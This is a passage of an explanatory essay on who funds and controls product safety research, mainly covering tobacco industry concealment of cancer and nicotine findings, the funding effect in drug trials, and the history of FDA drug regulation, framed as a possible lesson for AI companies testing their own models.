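# Industry-Funded and Independent Safety Research in Drugs, Cars and Tobacco, and What It Suggests for AI

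## Who can pay for, run and judge safety research

Safety research studies whether a product harms people, how badly, and under what conditions. Much of it requires things that only the manufacturer has, such as the product before launch, design records and customer complaints. The manufacturer knows the product best, but it also usually has the most to lose from bad news about it. The drug, car and tobacco industries have dealt with this conflict in three different ways. Companies that build advanced AI models now do much of their own safety testing, and the record of these older industries is some evidence of how far that testing should be relied on.

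### Six jobs in one study

A safety study, such as one testing whether a sleeping pill makes old people fall, involves at least six jobs, and different people can do each one.

1. Choosing the question. Somebody decides to count falls as well as hours slept.
2. Paying for the staff, the pills and the follow-up visits.
3. Running the study, which includes recruiting patients and picking the group to compare them with.
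4. Holding the data. Whoever keeps the patient records also decides who else may look at them.
5. Publishing the result, or leaving it in a drawer.
6. Judging it. A regulator, a court, a journal's reviewers or a doctor decides what the result means for the pill.

Readers can learn from the label "industry-funded" who paid for a study, but not who did the other five jobs. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* describes a wide range of company involvement in drug and medical device trials, from only supplying free pills to running the whole trial and publishing it with no academic authors.

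In *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018) recorded who did what in 200 fully company-funded trials from leading medical journals, each with at least one academic author. Funders took part in designing 92% of the trials and academics in 84%. Academics helped write up 99% and funders 87%. The gap was widest in the analysis, where funders took part in 73% of trials and academics in only 40%. The first author was an academic in 98% of cases, so first authorship is a poor guide to who analysed the data. Academics did everything themselves in only 8 of the 200 trials.

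Access to trial data is also uneven. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 heavily cited trials, 303 of which were funded only by industry. Industry staff alone analysed 37% of those 303, and only one had data already available to outsiders. Although the companies kept back patient data, 92% of these trials published their protocols (the written plans for the trials), compared with 72% of the rest.

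The word "sponsor" usually means the organization that pays for a study and is legally responsible for it, but in clinical trials these can be two organizations. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, defines the sponsor as whoever takes overall responsibility for starting and managing the trial. In one of its model entries, an Australian government research council pays for the trial and the University of Queensland is the sponsor.

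### What each party stands to lose

The manufacturer can in principle do every job except the final judging, and sometimes it does much of that too. A firm that can fix a fault cheaply has good reason to find it early, and most firms survive a recall. Problems arise when no fix would preserve the firm's profits. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives asbestos and oil as examples. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice the lung damage, because their own employees had it, and Exxon's scientists were making accurate forecasts of global warming by the late 1970s. Neither industry could fix the problem without harming its business, and according to the paper, both chose not to disclose what they knew.

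An insurer pays when a product hurts someone, so it benefits from learning about the dangers early enough to raise the premium or press for a safer design. But it mostly cares about harms that lead to claims against it, and has little reason to worry about a disease that appears thirty years later in another insurer's customer.

Only governments can force a firm to run a study or hand over records. But they are embarrassed when a product they approved turns out badly, and their research budgets depend on politics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the $43.8 billion that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, spent on research and development in 2024 with the $267 million that the US government spent over four years on grants for studying misinformation. The comparison is a bit unfair because most of Meta's money presumably goes on building products, but one percent of Meta's spending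 that year would still exceed the government's four-year total.

A charitable foundation has no sales at risk and can pay for research into questions that nobody else wants answered. But it has causes of its own, and it usually has no power to obtain a firm's data. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guideline, notes that governments and non-profit sponsors have also exerted undue influence on studies. Universities mostly rely on outside funding for their studies, so a scientist who finds a harm may lose the next grant even if the finding makes a good paper.

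Everyone on this list has an interest in the results, so it makes more sense to define independence by who controls the research than by who is disinterested. Research is independent when the firm whose product is being studied doesn't control the question, the conduct or the publication, whoever pays. Industry money can fund research that meets this definition. In the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), David Michaels of George Washington University gave as a good example the Health Effects Institute, which supports air pollution research with money from the US environmental regulator and car makers. University researchers don't always have this independence. When Meta let academics study its platforms' effects on the 2020 US election, it had to approve every experimental design, an arrangement the project's outside observer called "independence by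 permission".

*The ethics of human volunteer studies involving experimental exposure to pesticides* reports a disagreement about independence within an expert group. Some members argued that "full independence" means nothing, because every researcher has preconceptions and needs money from somewhere. Others replied that a direct commercial interest in the result is different in kind. The second view looks stronger, because preconceptions vary from scientist to scientist and partly cancel out, while a firm's interest in its own product always favors the same result.

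### The funding effect

The funding effect is the tendency of studies to favour the interests of whoever paid for them. Sheldon Krimsky, in *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012), traces the idea to the mid-1980s, when social scientists compared company-funded drug studies with those funded by non-profits or government agencies and found that the results correlated with the source of funding. In drug trials the effect is moderate, and standard checks on study quality do not explain it. A review cited in the Catalog of Bias' *Industry Sponsorship bias* found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results.

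This correlation does not by itself show that anyone did anything wrong. *The Funding Effect* (2013) gives an innocent explanation from Krimsky: companies may drop weak compounds long before a clinical trial, so the drugs that reach one ought to do well. That could account for part of the effect. It can't explain why tobacco-funded scientists were less likely than others to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer, since they were all studying the same smoke. It also does not fit well with a comparison of industry-funded trials in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. Trials in which the funder had more say over design, conduct and analysis reported larger benefits than comparable trials in which it had less, although both groups tested products that a company had already chosen to back.

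### Tilting the evidence without fraud

Bak-Coleman and colleagues list ways a company can shape the evidence on its products without breaking any scientific rules. Most of their examples come from social media. Their evidence comes from leaks, lawsuits and published studies, which are enough to show that these things happen but not how often.

The simplest way for a company to influence the evidence on safety is to withhold its internal results. Technology companies bind their scientists with non-disclosure agreements and decide what they may publish. Four Meta employees alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including by deleting evidence, and gave the US Congress documents to support the allegation. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Outsiders have almost no way to detect withheld results unless someone leaks them.

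A firm can also publish only its favorable results. Meta has published studies finding that Facebook helps people through grief, lengthens lives and increases voter turnout, and each of these findings may well be true. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure against hate speech that failed. Facebook has had hate speech since it began, so the company has presumably tried some measures that didn't work.

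The choice of study design leaves even more room for discretion. In 2010, Meta researchers counted a well-being benefit as real at p < 0.1, which means that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than one time in ten. The studies of the 2020 election used a stricter rule that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. In one of them, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. The correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, and the researchers deemed the effect not significant. It would have met the 2010 threshold even after the correction. The possible harm therefore had to meet a stricter standard than the benefit. This need not have been deliberate, since correcting for multiple tests is good practice and two different teams did the work fourteen years apart.

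Companies also fund or promote sound research that draws attention away from the harms of their own products, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial distraction. Coca-Cola funded work on inactivity as a cause of obesity. Tobacco companies promoted work on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, which it is. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* adds the example of the sugar industry, which paid for research into a vaccine against tooth decay when dentists might have been telling people to eat less sugar. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a count of food-industry projects in which 40% dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food.

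A firm can also withhold some or all of its data. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete everything they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Academics in a Meta data-sharing programme called Social Science One waited almost two years for a dataset. After several papers had used it, it emerged that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but an honest mistake does much the same damage when outsiders can't check the data against another source.

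*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) gives an overlapping list of 19 strategies, based on 68 publications on eight industries, including drugs and tobacco but not cars. The strategies include attacking individual scientists and lobbying over how much proof a regulator should demand, so a firm can also try to influence the people who judge studies without interfering with the studies themselves.

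### How money can tilt a field of honest scientists

Selective funding is the hardest of these methods to see. Suppose 100 honest scientists study the same product and each publish one paper a year. Thirty use a method that happens to miss a certain harm and the rest use one that catches it, so 30% of the papers find nothing wrong. The manufacturer then gives the thirty enough money to double their output and asks for nothing in return. They now publish 60 papers a year while the others still publish 70, so the share that finds nothing wrong rises to 60 out of 130, or 46%, even though nobody has changed their mind. If the money multiplies the thirty scientists' output by k, the share is 30k / (30k + 70), which passes one half once k is above about 2.3.

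The share of papers that use the method that misses the harm can grow over time. If new scientists learn their methods from older ones in proportion to how much the older ones publish, about 46 of the next hundred will use that method. With the same funding, they will write 63% of the papers.

Holman and Bruner (2017) named this process in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* and argue that it helped cause one of the worst drug disasters on record. Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so cardiologists hoped that drugs which suppress them would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard, which originated the idea, was wary of it and counted deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular beats, which takes days or weeks and costs far less. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and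 began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views did not change after he received the money. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs increased them, and estimates of how many people the drugs killed range from tens of thousands into the hundreds of thousands. Several industry-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which fits the claim that they were honest all along.

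To rule out the possibility that the money influenced people unconsciously, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which it can't. Twenty artificial scientists choose between a treatment that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule on their own results and their neighbours'. Their methods differ, and some favour the worse treatment. A company boosts the output of the scientists who use those methods, and newcomers tend to copy whoever is most productive. Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment. When all the scientists started with the same method, the company had nobody to select and the effect disappeared.

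Public grants for the most productive scientists, an obvious remedy, made things worse in the model because the company's money had made its favoured scientists productive. Grants helped only when the public funder ignored company-paid work in choosing whom to support. A model with twenty agents can't show how common these effects are in real fields, but it does show that checking each scientist's integrity, as most conflict-of-interest rules do, would miss them.

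### Why the three industries differ

A drug maker can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so the company can pay for and run the trials while the regulator judges the results. In the United States, car makers certify their own models and need no approval before sale, but insurers lose money as soon as cars crash, which gave them a reason to test cars and publish the scores. For most of the twentieth century, cigarette makers didn't have to prove anything before selling their products, and they had no safe version to switch to, so outsiders had to establish the harm while the companies paid for research that prolonged doubt about it.

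## Finding out whether a product is harmful: the tobacco companies' research

By the early 1950s, cigarette makers had to consider whether anyone should sell cigarettes at all. The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950. In November 1953, a statistical panel at the British Ministry of Health concluded that the association was real and that smoking probably caused the disease, but the ministry did not publish this finding.

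For the next four decades the American companies publicly paid outside scientists to find out whether smoking caused disease, and told smokers that nobody knew yet. Meanwhile, the companies' own scientists privately studied smoke and nicotine, often taking for granted what the companies denied.

### The Frank Statement

In December 1953 the heads of nearly all the major American cigarette companies met with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to December 14 and PBS's *A Council of War* to December 15. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, convinced the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it.

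On January 4, 1954, the companies ran a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It reached more than 400 newspapers and an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *TIRC Announced*, which reprints the text. The signers accepted that doctors of professional standing had carried out the recent cancer experiments on mice. But they cited unnamed "distinguished authorities" who saw no proof that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist of national repute would direct the research, advised by a board of scientists with no stake in the industry.

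The plan was close to independent research, since the companies would provide the money and outsiders would guide the work. But TobaccoTactics reports that Hill & Knowlton ran the Committee, and PBS describes the Committee's job as repeatedly promoting the idea that there was no proof of harm. In 1964 the Committee became the Council for Tobacco Research.

### How the Council chose its grants

The Council awarded its ordinary grants on the advice of a Scientific Advisory Board of academics. Money for what the Council called "special projects" bypassed the board. In the ruling in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, a federal case against the companies, Kessler (2006) found that executives and lawyers directed joint research of this kind. Lawyers also paid scientists from separate "special accounts", partly to develop witnesses for trials. According to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*,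 special projects with results against the industry's interest were never made public.

*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, an early study of leaked papers from the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson, concluded that scientific merit played little role in choosing outside projects. The industry used the results for publicity, to turn attention away from tobacco, and to influence policymakers, sometimes without the policymakers' knowledge. The leaked papers included many memos between lawyers, so they were likely to show lawyers at work. The study's conclusion probably fits the special projects better than the grants that went through the board.

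Lawyers were involved for two reasons. Anything a company learned about the harm of its product could help a sick smoker who sued, so somebody had to consider how a plaintiff would use each result. And if research went through a lawyer, the company could try to withhold it from a court as a confidential communication between lawyer and client. Addison Yeaman, Brown and Williamson's general counsel, called the Council the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy".

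The industry also published a newsletter for doctors and researchers. In a talk in the National Academies volume, David Michaels recalls a newsletter story headed "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". He also quotes the best-known sentence in the industry's files, from an internal memo: "Doubt is our product since it is the best means of competing" with the facts already in people's minds.

### What company scientists knew about cancer

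Some of the companies' own scientists accepted the link with cancer early. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research in 1953 and found that it tended to confirm a connection between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from the British industry visited American laboratories, tobacco companies and the Committee, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, wrote in 1962 that the evidence against cigarette smoke was overwhelming and that there was little evidence on the other side.

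This evidence does not show that the Frank Statement was an outright lie when it appeared. Kessler found that scientists had not reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964, and that the Surgeon General's report of 1964 represented one. A company could honestly have described the question as open in 1954, but not in 1970. Kessler also found that before 1964 the companies had recognized the growing evidence internally while publicly denying it.

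Reynolds's laboratory in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, studied how smoke affected the lungs of live animals. In 1970 the company closed it and dismissed the scientists, after its legal department had collected their notebooks. Closing a laboratory can hide existing results, and it also prevents further experiments whose results could be leaked or subpoenaed.

Outsiders still proved the link between smoking and cancer, despite the companies' silence. Epidemiologists needed only smokers, non-smokers and death certificates, and the companies could not block access to any of these. But the companies knew more about nicotine than almost anyone else.

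### Nicotine and the Philip Morris rats

In July 1963 Yeaman wrote a memo about nicotine research that Brown and Williamson's British parent company had paid for. He said that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. The memo was part of a discussion about whether to share the research with the Surgeon General's committee, which was preparing its report. The companies did not share it, and the committee's 1964 report called smoking a habit rather than an addiction.

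Philip Morris went much further. Its plans for 1969 included an informal attempt to teach a rat to seek out cigarette smoke. In April 1980 it hired the experimental psychologist Victor DeNoble to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, for studying how nicotine affects behavior. DeNoble described the work in detail about twenty years later in a sworn statement for the government, *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*.

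The company wanted a substitute for nicotine that would reward the brain in the same way without straining the heart. It could then replace the nicotine in tobacco with the substitute and sell a "safer" cigarette that people would still want to smoke. Chemists made several hundred candidate molecules, an outside consultant tested promising ones for effects on the heart, and DeNoble's group tried them on rats. The program was based on the idea that people smoke mainly for nicotine's effect on the brain, and DeNoble never heard anyone at the company seriously challenge that idea.

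To compare a new molecule with nicotine, the group needed a good test of how much rats wanted nicotine. They used self-administration, a method dating from 1962. Researchers surgically implant a tube in a rat's vein and put the rat in a chamber with two levers. One lever does nothing, and the other starts a pump that delivers the drug. If the rat presses the second lever more and more often, and keeps doing so, the drug is called a "reinforcer". The National Institute on Drug Abuse, a US government agency, used the same basic procedure to test whether a drug was likely to be abused.

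Outside researchers had tried this with nicotine in at least three earlier papers, but they had used food to get the rats to start pressing, so it was hard to tell whether the rats were working for nicotine or for food. DeNoble's group managed without food by delivering each dose in 3 to 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13. They used about 18 rats, each serving as its own control under different conditions. The rats kept pressing for nicotine. When the group cut the dose per press, the rats pressed more often, as one would expect if they were seeking the drug.

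The group then gave the rats one of two drugs that block nicotine's effects. Rats given mecamylamine, which blocks them in the brain, stopped taking nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks them only outside the brain, kept taking it. So the rats were pressing for nicotine's effects on the brain.

Nicotine was a weak reinforcer in these experiments: rats would not work as hard for it as for cocaine or amphetamine. Alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats, so this result does not rule out addiction in people. But DeNoble testified that self-administration alone does not prove addiction, and he had explained this to senior managers at the time. The experiments produced one important piece of the evidence that a regulator would have wanted.

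At a presentation in the New York office in late 1982, Ross Millhiser, a senior executive, asked, "Why should I risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever?" The company's managers and lawyers reviewed DeNoble's paper and approved it in January 1983. Early that year, lawyers arrived at the laboratory and spent about six months reviewing and copying its documents. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted the paper and planned to print it in September, but in July DeNoble's superiors ordered him to withdraw it. He recalled one of them explaining that the work was sensitive and that the New York office was worried about the timing.

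That November the company's president, Shep Pollack, came to watch the rats and asked whether the result meant that nicotine was addicting. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. On April 5, 1984, DeNoble's manager praised the group's work and then told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals that day. DeNoble heard that the company was shutting the lab because the research was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When he went back the following week to open a safe, the cages, equipment and data were gone.

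DeNoble asked permission to publish in 1985, and Philip Morris refused. After he and a colleague, Paul Mele, presented another nicotine study at a conference in 1986, a company lawyer wrote to remind him that he had signed a confidentiality agreement, which had no expiry date.

Much of this comes from DeNoble's memory, but several records from the time support it, including the laboratory's 1983 annual report and the lawyer's letter. He also described findings that outsiders would have struggled to make. His group found that nicotine and acetaldehyde, another substance in smoke, had a stronger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. A colleague then used the amounts of the two in existing brands to predict which cigarettes sold best, with an accuracy above 80% by DeNoble's account and 96% by the notes of a 1982 meeting. The company was keen on this work and kept it secret.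 DeNoble does not know whether Philip Morris ever used it to design a cigarette.

### Passive smoking

In the 1980s the dispute moved to second-hand smoke. European Environment Agency reviewers think the tobacco companies reused their methods from the 1950s. After an influential Japanese study in 1981 linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer, the industry commissioned a study to counter it. According to Rampton's summary of research by Mi-Kyung Hong and Lisa Bero, the published paper disclosed the tobacco funding but not that an industry scientist, an industry consultant and the industry's law firm had made key decisions about the method.

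Philip Morris, Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, and it funded at least 244 published studies over the following decade. Like the Council, it awarded money in two ways. A board of scientists reviewed some projects, and tobacco executives reviewed others. The projects the scientists reviewed mostly concerned indoor pollution other than tobacco smoke, while those the executives approved were more likely to yield evidence the industry could use against smoking bans. Many scientists who would not take money directly from a tobacco company accepted it from the Center.

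The Center also intervened when research produced unwelcome findings. It had a Dutch research organization remove 21 pages of analysis from a report on air quality in Scandinavian Airlines cabins. Arthur Penn of New York University found in some of his Center-funded studies that tobacco smoke increased plaque build-up in chickens' arteries, and the Center refused to fund any more of his work.

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero tried to measure the effect of industry ties. They collected 106 review articles and recorded whether each concluded that passive smoking was harmful and whether an author had links to the tobacco industry. Thirty-nine of the reviews (37%) found no harm.

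| Authors | Found no harm | Found harm | Share finding no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to the tobacco industry | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| No known link | 10 | 65 | 13% |

The odds of a no-harm conclusion were therefore 29 to 2 for linked authors and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94. Barnes and Bero calculated an odds ratio of 88.4 after adjusting for article quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, none of which predicted the conclusion. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.4 to 476.5, mainly because only two linked reviews found harm. Even the lower bound is far larger than the 27% difference that reviewers have found in drug studies, though the two figures use different measures.

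The industry may have sought out people who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful, so we can't tell from the odds ratio how many authors changed their minds for money. Either way, a policymaker reading the reviews in the 1990s would have seen what looked like a divided field, when most of the disagreement came from authors with links to one industry.

### How the concealment came out

Congressman Henry Waxman released DeNoble's withdrawn paper to the public on March 31, 1994. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive or that it had suppressed the results. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* included the company's accurate reply that it had published some of DeNoble's nicotine research. Waxman conceded that the company had probably broken no law by withholding the paper, since it owned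 the laboratory and employed the researchers.

Two weeks later, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified before Waxman's subcommittee that nicotine was not addictive. This claim was easier to defend because many people still took "addiction" to mean intoxication or severe withdrawal. William Campbell of Philip Morris told the subcommittee, "I'm a smoker and I'm not a drug addict." Under pressure, the executives agreed to hand over their animal research, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994).

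That spring several thousand pages of Brown and Williamson's internal papers reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had worked on the company's documents, had secretly copied the papers, which included Yeaman's 1963 memo. Glantz and his colleagues published their analysis in 1995 and expanded it into a book, *The Cigarette Papers*, the next year.

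Lawsuits then released far more documents than the leak had. Minnesota sued the companies to recover the cost of treating smokers, and its lawyers demanded millions of internal files. The judge rejected many of the companies' claims that their papers were confidential legal communications, and the 1998 settlement required them to open a public depository. Litigation has now released more than 47 million pages. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* credits these documents with changing how public health officials deal with the industry. One document from 1989 showed that tobacco companies knew voluntary marketing agreements didn't work but promoted them anyway to avoid binding rules.

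The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law Congress wrote to target organized crime. The US Department of Justice records that in 2004 the court partly granted sanctions against Philip Morris for destroying evidence and found violations by eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level".

In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held the companies liable for racketeering and for conspiring to commit it (*Final Judgment and Remedial Order*). Her opinion ran to 1,653 pages, but she imposed only minor penalties because an appeals court had restricted what she could order, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. The 1998 settlement between the companies and the states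 had already dissolved the Council and the Center, and *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that Kessler also barred the companies from recreating them in another form.

Much of this history comes from the companies' opponents. The historian Allan Brandt, for example, was an expert witness for the government (*United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*). But the companies wrote the key documents themselves, and anyone can now read them. The delay in releasing them is harder to excuse. More than thirty years passed between Yeaman's memo and its publication, and it took a stolen box of papers, a congressional inquiry and several very large lawsuits to make the documents public.

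### Sound studies that helped the companies

Much of the science the Council paid for was respectable. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed the Council's grantees for *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (1991), and nearly all who replied considered smoking addictive and a cause of serious disease. It would be unfair to treat these scientists as hired liars, and foolish to reject their work on cell biology because of who paid for it.

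The tobacco companies benefited from funding scientists even when the scientists did honest work. A study of how cells turn cancerous can be excellent science and have no bearing on whether cigarettes cause cancer. Each grant still let the companies tell the public that scientists were looking into the matter, and a good university's name made the claim more convincing.

A small study could also be useful to the industry because an inconclusive result could be reported as reassuring. In 1986 Peter Lee, a statistician and tobacco industry consultant, published a study of passive smoking with several colleagues. Peto and Doll (1986) pointed out in *Passive smoking* that its estimate for non-smokers married to smokers rested on only 47 lung cancer patients. The study estimated that their risk was 10% higher than normal, with confidence limits from half to 2.4 times the normal risk. That range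 is too wide to show either that passive smoking is dangerous or that it is safe. *The Times* of London nevertheless ran the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger" and described a study of over 12,000 people. The industry's Tobacco Advisory Council began using the story within three days.

Lee (1986), in *Passive smoking*, fairly replied that the paper's conclusion, that any effect was small and might not exist, rested on all the available evidence, not just those 47 patients. But the two sides' estimates were close. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, put the extra risk of lung cancer at between 20% and 50%, and Lee's own pooled estimate from all published studies was about 30%. Lee's paper discussed only the biases that would make passive smoking look worse than it is, whereas Peto and Doll thought the errors could run in either direction. Considering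 only the errors that inflate the estimate can lead someone to dismiss the same 30% entirely. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, criticized Lee's later book on the subject for not disclosing Lee's tobacco consultancy.

A 2003 study by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat, partly paid for by the Center for Indoor Air Research, found little link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer or heart disease. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom argued that critics were attacking the study's funding because they disliked its result. He also argued that one critic, Jonathan Samet, had not declared in several publications that he had testified against tobacco companies. If so, Samet should have declared it. But the American Cancer Society objected mainly to the study's design, not its funding. The participants had enrolled in 1959, when almost everyone breathed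 smoke at work and in public whether or not they lived with a smoker. The study was therefore comparing people who breathed a lot of smoke with people who breathed somewhat more, which would have made any real difference in risk look closer to zero.

Philip Morris also used true results selectively. When DeNoble's group stopped giving nicotine to rats that had received it for a long time, the rats' behavior did not change. Many scientists then regarded withdrawal symptoms as a classic sign of addiction, so this result favored the company. DeNoble's manager called it the most important of his findings "for PM and the industry", and it was the only study the company encouraged him to publish. Philip Morris refused permission to publish another experiment, which showed that rats developed tolerance and needed higher doses to get the same effect. Both experiments may have been sound, but a scientist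 who saw only the first would have been misled about nicotine.

### Nicotine and vaping research today

The same companies now sell e-cigarettes, which are probably much less harmful than smoking and help some smokers quit. Their research on these products is harder to dismiss, because a favorable finding may well be correct. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a January 2025 review by the medical research network Cochrane, found that 15 of the 83 studies that reported their funding had support from the tobacco or vaping industry. The reviewers marked each of the 15 with an asterisk and, where these studies contributed to a pooled result, checked whether leaving them out would change it.

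The November 2025 update of *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* shows that a study's funder doesn't always reveal its researchers' ties to the tobacco industry. The review puts an asterisk on trials that Juul Labs or a subsidiary of Imperial Brands paid for. It also puts one on a 2023 trial funded by the National Institute on Drug Abuse. The trial's lead author had declared research support from Philip Morris International, Altria and Juul, along with an agreement to sell patents to Philip Morris International.

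Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* lists several journals that refuse tobacco-funded research, including *PLOS Medicine* since 2010 and the *BMJ* since 2013. It also describes a 2017 review of tobacco papers in a toxicology journal, which found that 76% of the papers with industry-affiliated authors drew conclusions that served the industry and none drew unfavorable ones. The ANR Foundation's *Tobacco Industry Influence Bibliography* includes a May 2025 article by Soule and colleagues on hidden flaws in industry-funded e-cigarette studies, and a July 2026 article by Han and colleagues that uses the companies' internal documents to trace the industry's influence on breast cancer research.

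For a product that might save lives, Cochrane's approach seems better than a ban, because manufacturers hold data on their own devices that nobody else has. But reviewers can only flag studies they can find, and they would not have found DeNoble's paper on the rats.

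## Testing a drug before sale: trials run by the manufacturer under public rules

Philip Morris could close DeNoble's laboratory and keep the results to itself because no official had a right to ask for them. A company with a new medicine also tests its own product, often with a lot of money at stake. But it can't sell the medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and agreed that the drug works and is safe enough. Most doctors accept the results of trials run this way, though it would have been unwise to do so before 1962.

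### Testimonials, thalidomide and the 1962 law

In the 1930s some American diabetics gave up insulin for Banbar, a patent medicine made from milk sugar and horsetail. According to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, when the government took the maker to court, the maker produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched a sample of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The maker still won, because the government had to prove intent to defraud.

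In 1937 another company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a chemical related to antifreeze and sold it without testing it on animals or people. The mixture killed more than 100 customers. Congress responded in 1938 by making companies send safety data to the FDA before selling a new drug. The agency had 60 days to object and could extend that to 180. If it did not object, the company could start selling. The data were often poor. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that a company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians and collect replies such as "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

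In September 1960, the FDA received an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, under the brand name Kevadon. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed it, found the safety evidence more anecdotal than clinical. Each time she told the company that its application was incomplete, the 60-day review period restarted. She had still not approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia discovered that it caused severe birth defects. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the company had by then given thalidomide to 1,200 American physicians without the agency's knowledge, and 17 births of deformed babies in the United States were linked to the drug. Many of the patients did not know the drug was experimental.

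Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry for several years, at first mainly about prices. In October 1962 both houses of Congress passed his reforms unanimously. U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) requires a company to provide "substantial evidence" that its drug does what the label claims. The statute defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", some of them on patients, run by experts with the right training and experience, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the claims are true. A company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not objected. Companies also had to report animal tests before trying a drug on people. Researchers had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and, with some exceptions, get their consent. Officials could inspect and copy the records.

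The effectiveness rule would probably not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Kelsey stopped it by stubbornly applying the 1938 safety rule. The new rules on animal tests, consent and records more directly addressed what Merrell had done wrong.

### How the older drugs fared

The 1962 law also required the FDA to review the effectiveness of every drug it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. The agency hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up thirty expert panels. The panels used company files, published research and their own experience to rate each claim made for a drug on a scale from "effective" to "ineffective".

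By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 cases still pending. Nearly a third of the products failed, although companies had been selling them to doctors for years. This is probably the best evidence of how reliable manufacturers' judgment was when nobody checked it. The failure rate somewhat overstates the number of useless drugs, because a product could fail for lack of good trials, and a company may not have thought an old, cheap product worth a new trial.

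Companies fought the withdrawals in court, and Upjohn at first won an order protecting Panalba, a combination drug. The FDA then wrote a definition of a well-controlled study and refused to hold a hearing on any old drug unless its maker had positive results from at least two clinical studies. Junod reports that by the end of 1971 the agency had handled dozens of hearing requests and had not found the company's data good enough in any of them. The FDA was deciding disputes in which it was a party, but the courts upheld the approach. The two-study standard for new drugs developed in the same period, helped by the statute's use of the plural "investigations".

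### The steps to approval, and how to cheat at each

Before testing a drug in people, a company must send the FDA its animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first human study. It may begin the study after 30 days unless the agency objects. The people who run the animal tests have the best opportunity to cheat, because hardly anyone else sees the animals.

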